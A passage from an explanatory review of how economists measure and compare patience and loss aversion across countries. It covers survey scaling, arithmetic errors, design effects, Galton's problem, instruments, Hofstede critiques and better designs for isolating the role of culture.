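The amounts of money in the questions have to be comparable too. The GPS set each amount to the same share of the country's median income as in Germany, so €100 in the German version became about 160,000 dong in Vietnam. Kosfeld and colleagues instead based their payments on the price of a similar food item in each country. The two methods can give very different amounts. If a country's median income is a tenth of Germany's but food costs half as much, €100 becomes €10 by the first method and €50 by the second.

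People are usually more patient about larger sums, but the effect seems too weak to explain much of the variation. In the survey by Ruggeri and colleagues, only 13.8% of participants switched to waiting when the amounts were ten times as large, and a fivefold difference should change fewer answers.

### Arithmetic in matching questions

INTRA's matching questions asked students to name an amount for a ten-year delay, which is hard to do without compound interest. To give up $100 now, someone who wants 20% a year should ask for $120 in one year or about $619 in ten years. A student who adds $20 for each year would ask for $300 in ten years. In the β-δ formula, her answers give a β of 0.92 and a δ of 0.90, so her failure to compound looks like present bias.

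The table shows the same calculation for students who add a fixed amount for each year of waiting.

| Extra for each year | Answer for one year | Answer for ten years | β | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $120 | $300 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| $50 | $150 | $600 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| $100 | $200 | $1,100 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| $200 | $300 | $2,100 | 0.41 | 0.81 |

These students differ only in how much they want for waiting, but nearly all of the difference appears in β. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern between groups of countries, where β varied widely and δ hardly at all. The median answers in their survey, equivalent to $200 after one year and about $1,276 after ten, are also close to the third row. These medians come from two separate questions, so they don't prove that students reasoned this way. But simple addition could produce much of the present bias in the survey, and differences in β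 between countries may reflect differences in general impatience.

Some of INTRA's measures also agree with the GPS more closely than others. In Rieger and colleagues' figures, GPS patience correlates at 0.63 with the share of students who waited a month for more money, at 0.54 with β and at only 0.38 with δ. Arithmetic errors may have weakened the last two correlations, but δ should agree less anyway, because it describes delays between future years, while the GPS question is about a delay that starts today.

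Choosing between two sums takes less arithmetic, so numeracy should matter less in the GPS. Falk and colleagues find that people who rate themselves one point higher at maths are 0.028 standard deviations more patient. Even a three-point difference between two countries would correspond to a gap in patience of less than 0.1 standard deviations. The estimate may be too low, though, because people probably rate their maths by local standards as well.

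### Measuring losses

Comparisons of loss aversion between countries rest on much weaker checks. The paid gambles in the five-country study offered a prize or nothing, with no possible loss, so the study contains no evidence on λ. The findings that payment makes little difference concern choices about time and may not hold for losses. People may take more risks when a $100 loss is imaginary than when they could lose their own money.

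Experimenters can't easily make volunteers pay for their losses, so in the 30-country experiment, l'Haridon and Vieider first gave students enough money to cover any loss. Suppose a student with a λ of 2 receives €20 and then considers a coin flip that could win her €20. If she already regards the money as hers, she will risk up to €10, and her measured λ will be 2. If she still thinks of it as the experimenters' money, losing only makes the gift smaller, so she might risk the whole €20, and her measured λ would be 1. Measured λ could therefore differ between countries because their students differ in how soon they treat a gift as their own.

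In a separate US study of coin flips, many people accepted gambles that lose money on average. Chapman and colleagues, who ran the study, tested a related explanation, that people take into account that they can't lose more than the study gave them. A model with this assumption described the choices very poorly, which makes the explanation less likely for Americans, but not necessarily for students in 30 countries.

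The range of amounts on offer also matters. Chapman and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people looked more loss averse when the possible wins and losses covered unequal ranges. One reason may be that people who are unsure choose something near the middle of a list. In the 30-country experiment, the possible losses ran from €20 down to €3. If the rows were evenly spaced, a student who switched in the middle would have risked about €11.50 to win €20. By INTRA's method that gives a λ of 1.74, close to the average for men in the experiment (1.76). Some of the agreement between countries may therefore come from students everywhere choosing the middle of the same list.

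Student samples are a bigger problem for loss aversion than for patience, because American students gave losses much more weight than the American public did. Adults under 35 with a college education resembled the students, and only 31% of them gave losses less weight than gains. Random error seems no worse for loss aversion than for other preferences. When Chapman and colleagues surveyed 2,000 people twice, six months apart, each person's measured loss aversion (λ) was as stable as their risk aversion and discounting.

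### Whether different surveys agree

The main reply to these doubts is that surveys with very different questions rank countries similarly. Rieger and colleagues argue that ten measures of time preference share one common factor. Their index correlates at 0.82 with the share of INTRA students who waited and at 0.89 with GPS patience. But the index includes both measures, so high correlations are inevitable. Even the average of two unrelated measures correlates at 0.71 with each of them. An average of the INTRA and GPS measures, which correlate at 0.63 with each other, would correlate at 0.90 with each.

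The correlation of 0.63 is therefore the better measure of agreement. It is substantial for surveys that used different questions and different kinds of respondent, and it means that the surveys share about 40% of their variation between countries. A mistranslation or a badly scaled amount in one survey would not reappear in the other, so such errors can't explain the variation they share.

Another of the ten measures, the pace-of-life score, doesn't rely on survey answers. It is higher in countries where people walk faster and public clocks are more accurate, and it correlates at 0.60 with GPS patience across 23 countries. Poor arithmetic and different uses of rating scales can't have affected walking speed. But countries with high scores also tend to be rich, and wealth could produce both a faster pace of life and greater patience.

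Rieger and colleagues tried to allow for this. Their index still predicts countries' schooling and credit ratings, among other things, after they control for national income. But it then adds only 3 to 5 percentage points to the share of variation explained, and its link with petrol prices is no longer statistically significant. Most of what the index predicts about a country can also be predicted from the country's income. Agreement between surveys is good evidence that the differences in answers are real, but it can't show whether people in rich countries care more about the future or just find it easier to wait.

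The 2026 comparison by Becker and colleagues also found broad agreement between the main data sets. Some of the remaining differences between methods could arise because people's self-assessments differ from their choices about money. The staircase is probably the best existing question for comparing patience between countries, and differences as large as the one between Western Europe and Latin America are unlikely to come from wording, amounts or arithmetic. Doubt about whether the money would be paid is harder to rule out as a cause, because it could affect every survey in the same way.

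## Can comparisons between countries show what culture does?

Surveys broadly agree with one another, which suggests that average patience really differs between countries. To test whether culture is the reason, researchers usually run a regression that relates people's answers to national scores such as individualism. The results often look very precise because thousands of people took part, but much of that precision disappears once the calculation accounts for the small number of countries.

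### Thousands of students, 45 countries

Every student in a country has the same national individualism score, so a regression that relates students' patience to this score in effect compares country averages. Anything else particular to one country, such as a recent banking crisis or an odd translation of the questions, shifts all its students' answers together and can look like an effect of individualism.

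The design effect measures how much information this costs. It is the factor by which the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) grows because people come in groups:

design effect = 1 + (people per country − 1) × between-country share

Suppose a sample about the size of INTRA's in 2011 has 5,903 students from 45 countries, or about 131 per country. If 10% of the variation in answers lies between countries, a figure chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 130 × 0.1 = 14. A regression that treats the students as independent then gives standard errors that are too small by a factor of √14, or about 3.7. Correcting for this reduces a t-statistic of 5.9 to about 1.6, below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

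| Between-country share | Design effect | A t-statistic of 5.9 becomes | Independent people who would be as informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1,640 |
| 5% | 7.5 | 2.2 | 790 |
| 10% | 14 | 1.6 | 420 |
| 20% | 27 | 1.1 | 220 |

The relevant share is what remains after accounting for the regression's variables, so it is probably lower than the 14% to 20% that the large patience surveys found. Adding countries would help much more than surveying more students in the same countries. With a 10% share, doubling the sample to 262 students per country would raise the last column only from about 420 to 436, and no number of students could raise it above 450.

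Researchers can avoid the error by clustering their standard errors by country, which allows for any resemblance between people from the same country. A clustered t-statistic needs no further reduction. The weight an INTRA estimate for a Hofstede dimension deserves therefore depends on whether its standard error was clustered, since an unclustered t-statistic of 5 could be weak evidence and a clustered one of 3 would be fairly strong. Comparisons between people in the same country, such as l'Haridon and Vieider's test of students' own values, mostly avoid the problem.

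Splitting countries into regions doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Matters Arising* (2025), a comment on a study of climate change and economic growth, examines data that divide each country into about 20 regions. The average correlation between regions of the same country was 0.65, so by the formula above, 20 such regions contain about as much information as 1.5 independent ones.

The pension-fund study of loss aversion avoids this error because it uses one figure per country, but it has only 30 countries. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant. Individualism and national income also have a correlation of 0.66 in that sample, so the 30 countries provide only as much information for separating their effects as about 17 countries would if the two were uncorrelated.

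### Neighbours and relatives

Clustering standard errors by country treats Sweden, Norway and Denmark as three separate pieces of evidence. These countries have closely related languages, a Lutheran past and high incomes, so if Swedes are patient and individualistic, Norwegians and Danes probably are too. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 in response to a comparison of marriage customs.

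When neighbouring countries resemble each other, unrelated traits can correlate across countries. In *Neighbours and relatives*, Bromham and Yaxley (2023) report that parasites correlate with Olympic medals, cheese consumption and traffic accidents. Patience is especially vulnerable to this problem because, in the GPS, the split between the 14 countries of Western Europe, North America and Australia and the other 62 accounts for roughly half of the variation in patience between countries. Any trait that split countries into the same two groups would therefore correlate with patience at about 0.7 (the square root of a half), even if it had no causal connection to patience.

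In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) generated artificial data for 236 nations to find out how often this produces false results. The two traits in each data set had no effect on each other, but nearby or culturally related nations had similar values. The table shows how often each method wrongly found a link when this resemblance accounted for 80% of the variation in both traits. A reliable method would do so about 5% of the time.

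| Method | Nearby nations alike | Related nations alike |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 77% | 36% |
| Indicators for language families | Over 50% | 32% |
| Standard errors adjusted for distance | At least 40% | Little improvement |
| Indicators for continents | 35% | Little improvement |
| Control for the predictor's average within 2,000 km | 6% | Little improvement |
| Model in which nearby nations resemble each other | 23% | Still too many |
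| Model in which nations with related languages resemble each other | Still too many | No excess |

Controlling for the 2,000 km average nearly eliminates false links between neighbours, but it also misses many real ones. The two models in the last rows detect real links better, and each works best when countries resemble each other in the way it assumes. Wang and colleagues added indicators for clusters of culturally similar countries to some of their regressions. These indicators work much like the continent indicators, so they probably remove only part of the problem.

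Few researchers use any of these methods. Claessens and colleagues found that only 8% of 50 highly cited articles on cultural values contained any analysis that tried to allow for such resemblance. They also re-analysed 12 published correlations with the two models. Half could no longer be distinguished from zero, but four of the six correlations involving cultural values held up. They tested only a simple version of each correlation, so the result is a warning about the field and doesn't refute particular papers.

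### What the spatial tests find for patience

Conley and Kelly (2024) tested the farming account of patience more directly. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, they re-ran one leading regression from each of 30 studies that trace present-day differences to the distant past, including Galor and Özak's. For Galor and Özak's regression, they repeatedly replaced the crop yields with artificial numbers that had a similar geographical pattern but no connection with patience. The artificial yields should have looked significant in 5% of runs but did so in 17%, so the original standard errors were too small.

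The real crop yields still produced a stronger result than about 99% of the artificial ones. When Conley and Kelly also controlled for latitude and world region, the p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.016, and the real yields produced a stronger result than about 96% of the artificial ones. In another test, they kept the real yields and replaced the outcome with a regional trend plus random noise. With the same controls, about 5.5% of these artificial outcomes gave a result as strong as the real one, just over the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

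So the farming result is weaker than it first appeared, but it holds up better than many others. Ten of the 30 results lost significance at the 5% level with these simple controls alone. Conley and Kelly then applied a stricter method, which removes more complicated geographical patterns and allows for similarities between places within a few very large groups. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Conley and Kelly stress that an effect may exist even where the data are too weak to measure it.

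Other researchers think such critiques go too far. In *Persistence*, Voth questions their validity and concludes that the past does influence the present, although he agrees that misattribution and selective reporting are common problems. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against treating all similarity between countries the same way. Two countries may be alike because of an unmeasured common cause, or because they share ancestors or exchanged ideas, or their similarity may only make the data less informative. Each case needs a different treatment.

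If families pass patience down, related countries should resemble each other, so a method that removes all resemblance between them also removes evidence that they do. Becker and colleagues found much less of this resemblance for patience than for risk-taking, so correcting for ancestry may matter less for patience. Correcting for geography probably matters more, since the most patient countries are concentrated in a few regions.

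None of these re-analyses includes loss aversion (λ), but the same concern applies to it. In INTRA, λ was higher in countries with more Orthodox Christians. Most of these countries are close to each other and were once communist, so a dozen of them may provide little more evidence than one or two.

### Countries and individuals can show opposite patterns

A sound link between national averages may be absent or reversed among individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy (a correlation of about −0.5), but foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely than others to be illiterate (about 0.1). This happened because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the existing population was more literate.

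Attitudes to risk follow a similar pattern. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, richer people are often more willing to take risks than poorer people in the same country, but people in richer countries are often less willing on average than people in poorer countries. Someone who knew only the national averages would wrongly conclude that money makes people cautious. Perhaps people at all income levels in rich countries are more careful for some other reason, such as having more to lose or better insurance.

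A link can also have the same direction among countries and among individuals but differ in strength. Averaging over 1,000 people removes most of the differences between individuals, so correlations between countries tend to be high. If individualism correlates with patience at 0.5 across countries, it explains a quarter of the variation between countries. But only 13.5% of all the variation in GPS patience lies between countries, so a country's individualism score explains about 3.4% of the variation between people, a correlation of 0.18.

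### Could blood types and religion affect patience by another route?

When Wang and colleagues used blood types and religion as instruments, they had to assume that neither affects patience except through the Hofstede scores. But the mix of blood types in a country depends on where its people's ancestors lived. Group B, for example, is common in South and Central Asia and much rarer in Western Europe. A country's blood types are therefore somewhat correlated with its climate, colonial history and income, any of which could affect patience.

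Religion could influence people's choices in more obvious ways. Islamic law forbids interest, so a devout Muslim may react differently from other people to an offer of extra money for waiting, whatever their views on individualism. Religious communities also ran schools, and schooling may teach people to plan ahead.

*Can Trust Explain Patience?* (Pfann and Pfann, 2024) finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in trust across countries raises patience by at least 10% of its own variation. If religion affects how much people trust each other, part of its effect on patience could also come through trust. That part would still be an effect of culture, but it would appear in the regression as an effect of individualism or whichever Hofstede score was included.

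Suppose, for example, that countries with 10 percentage points more Protestants score 5 points higher on individualism and are 0.05 standard deviations more patient. The method attributes all the extra patience to individualism, so it estimates that 10 points of individualism add 0.10 standard deviations. If 0.03 of the 0.05 came from better schools, the true figure would be 0.04. The error is larger when the instrument is weakly linked to the value. If those countries scored only 1 point higher on individualism, the 0.03 from schools would by itself produce an estimate of 0.30.

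Researchers who have several instruments can check whether the instruments give similar estimates. Agreement is reassuring only if the instruments would go wrong in different ways. Blood types and religions both follow the historical spread of peoples and empires, so estimates based on them could agree and both be wrong. The instruments address the worry that patience shapes values, but they are much less convincing as evidence that a particular value causes patience.

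### Does controlling for income remove part of culture's effect?

Whether a regression should control for national income depends on what causes what, which the regression can't determine. Suppose patience correlates with individualism at 0.60 and with income at 0.63, and individualism correlates with income at 0.66. The 0.60 is invented, but the other two figures are close to those in the GPS and in the pension-fund study. In a regression without income, a country one standard deviation higher on individualism is 0.60 standard deviations more patient. Controlling for income reduces this difference to 0.33.

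The same three correlations fit two accounts. If wealth makes people more individualistic, for instance because they no longer depend on relatives, then 0.33 is the better estimate of individualism's effect on patience, and the rest of the original link arises because wealth affects both. But if individualism helps countries grow rich, and wealth then makes people patient, individualism's total effect is 0.60, of which 0.27 comes through income. In that case, controlling for income would remove nearly half of culture's effect.

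Controlling for income is a bigger problem if patience itself makes countries rich, as Sunde and colleagues think possible. Suppose that individualism and patience each raise income but have no effect on each other. Among equally rich countries, the less individualistic ones would tend to be more patient, because something other than individualism must have made them rich. Controlling for income would then create a negative link between individualism and patience that doesn't otherwise exist.

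Income can also be too weak a control. Two countries with the same GDP per person may have very different courts, banks and histories of inflation. If individualistic countries tend to have more reliable banks, part of the effect of banks will look like an effect of individualism even after the regression controls for GDP. In the 2016 INTRA article, Hofstede scores were still linked with waiting after controlling for GDP, inflation and growth. This is some evidence that more than current prosperity is involved, but the size of the link doesn't measure how much culture contributes.

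### Does long-term orientation already contain patience?

Of Hofstede's dimensions, long-term orientation is the most likely to give a circular explanation of patience. The version based on the World Values Survey uses questions about thrift and tradition. Someone who says children should learn thrift is already expressing an attitude to saving, so the score may partly measure the patience it is meant to explain.

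Long-term orientation and time preference overlap less than their definitions suggest. Rieger and colleagues report that this version of long-term orientation correlates at 0.36 with GPS patience across 61 countries, and at 0.29 with the share of INTRA students who chose to wait, across 51. It has no clear correlation with INTRA's β (−0.17) or δ (−0.05). These correlations should be much higher if the score were just another measure of time preference.

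The weak correlations also make it unclear what the score measures. The score is not reliably correlated with how future-oriented people in the GLOBE project said their society was (0.23). Where the score is high, people were less likely to say that their society should be more future-oriented (−0.43). These two GLOBE measures also correlate negatively with each other (−0.27). A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about culture and patience depending on which of these "national values" they used in the regression.

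The risk of circularity is greater when a study uses long-term orientation scores to predict saving. It is smaller for Galor and Özak, who treat the scores mainly as the outcome.

### Other criticisms of Hofstede's scores

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known criticism of the scores in 2002. He objected that Hofstede inferred the culture of whole nations from the staff of one company, IBM, and that some samples were very small. In 15 countries Hofstede had fewer than 200 questionnaires. In Pakistan, 37 employees answered the first survey and 70 the second. McSweeney also rejected the assumption that a nation has one shared culture that workplace questionnaires can reveal.

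Hofstede replied that measuring differences between countries requires matched samples, not representative ones. He also pointed to hundreds of significant correlations between his scores and other national data. He conceded that nations are not ideal units for studying culture but said they are usually the only ones available.

His defence of small samples is partly convincing. Suppose 107 people answer the four questions of the modern individualism score, and their answers typically differ from the average by one point on the five-point scale. With a weight of 35 per question, the standard error of the score is about 7 points. That is too large to separate countries with similar scores, but small compared with the gap between the most and least individualistic countries. His defence of using one company is weaker. IBM employees in Pakistan around 1970 were probably a much more select group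 than those in Sweden, so matching people by employer doesn't make them equally typical of their countries.

Hofstede's correlations with other national data are also weaker evidence because countries are not independent observations (Galton's problem). Claessens and colleagues found strong evidence that individualism is similar in countries with shared cultural ancestry. Individualism scores separate rich Western countries from the rest, as do many other national statistics. A hundred correlations with such statistics could therefore largely reflect that one division.

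Critics have also called the scores outdated, since Hofstede collected the original data between 1967 and 1973. He answered that the differences between national cultures have centuries-old roots. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn gave him some support in 2015 by comparing generations. Younger people scored higher on individualism, but countries' relative positions had changed little. Comparisons between countries depend mainly on these positions, so the age of the data is probably a smaller problem than what the questions measure.

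### Designs that do better

Researchers can make more progress by comparing people who share more of their circumstances, or by following one country over time.

| Design | What it holds constant | Result in favour of culture | Result against culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions within a country | Currency, national law and the survey's amounts | Regions with similar incomes differ in patience, and the gaps follow people's ancestry or language | The gaps disappear among regions with similar incomes and recent histories |
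| Children of migrants | Present surroundings | Children resemble the parents' home country even when the families had similar money and schooling | Children from similar families answer alike, wherever their parents came from |
| Repeated surveys of a country | Whatever does not change in that country | Patience barely moves after prices or incomes change | People of all ages become more or less patient soon after the change |

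Chowdhury, Puente-Beccar and colleagues (2025) compared places within one country in *Spatial Patterns in the Formation of Economic Preferences*. They used paid choices and survey questions to measure the patience of nearly 6,000 children aged 6 to 16 in four districts of Bangladesh, and recorded where each child lived. The characteristics of the children and their families, including the parents' own preferences, explained up to 14% of the variation in patience. Parents' preferences accounted for about 6 percentage points of this. Where a child lived explained another 5 to 6 points, about as much as the parents' preferences.

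The resemblance between children fell most sharply at the edge of the village. Floods and droughts usually affect more than one village, and a village's recorded disasters explained only a small part of the pattern. This suggests that children learn patience partly from the people around them, which is close to what most researchers mean by culture. But Chowdhury and colleagues defined the local environment broadly, to include schools and local institutions as well. If the same interviewer questioned all the children in a village, that could also make their answers more alike.

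The results also give reason for caution about surveys that recruit students at one university per country. If patience varies this much between villages, a sample from one city may differ from the rest of its country for purely local reasons, and the country average will not show this.

Comparing regions within a country doesn't isolate culture either. An experimental study cited by Chowdhury and colleagues found more trust in two northern Italian cities than in two southern ones. The cities share a national government, but the north is also much richer and has better public services. To separate culture from these differences, researchers would need places where people of different cultures share the same economy and administration. The bilingual Italian city where Sutter and colleagues tested German- and Italian-speaking children meets this condition only in part, because the two groups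 may differ in income and schooling.

Studying migrants' children removes most differences in present surroundings, but their parents chose to leave and may not be typical of their home country. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring parents' patience before they emigrate, or by studying groups who had little choice about leaving. Design effects also limit these studies. If 2,500 children of migrants have parents from 40 countries, a test of what they inherited from those countries is again a comparison of about 40 groups. If families' resemblance to people in their country of origin faded over several generations, that would support cultural transmission, since children and grandchildren gradually pick up local habits. It would also count against a purely genetic explanation, unless the families had married into the local population.

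Repeated surveys are probably the best way to test whether present living conditions explain the differences between countries. In Argentina, prices more than tripled during 2023, and inflation then fell steeply. If surveys asking new samples the same questions found that Argentines of every age had become much more patient within two or three years, their earlier impatience could hardly be an old cultural trait. If only people who reached adolescence after the inflation became more patient, that would fit Bertermann's finding that crises during adolescence have lasting effects. Little change at any age would support the cultural explanation, but it could also mean that people don't yet trust the lower inflation to last.

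Repeated surveys can't measure the effect of a culture that stays the same, because comparing a country with itself over time removes everything constant, including that effect. They can only show how much of the difference between countries is left for culture to explain. The single round of the GPS, in 2012, can't show this. For loss aversion, researchers would first have to include a mixed gamble, which offers both a possible gain and a possible loss, in a large representative survey, because the existing student samples are too small to compare regions or the children of migrants.
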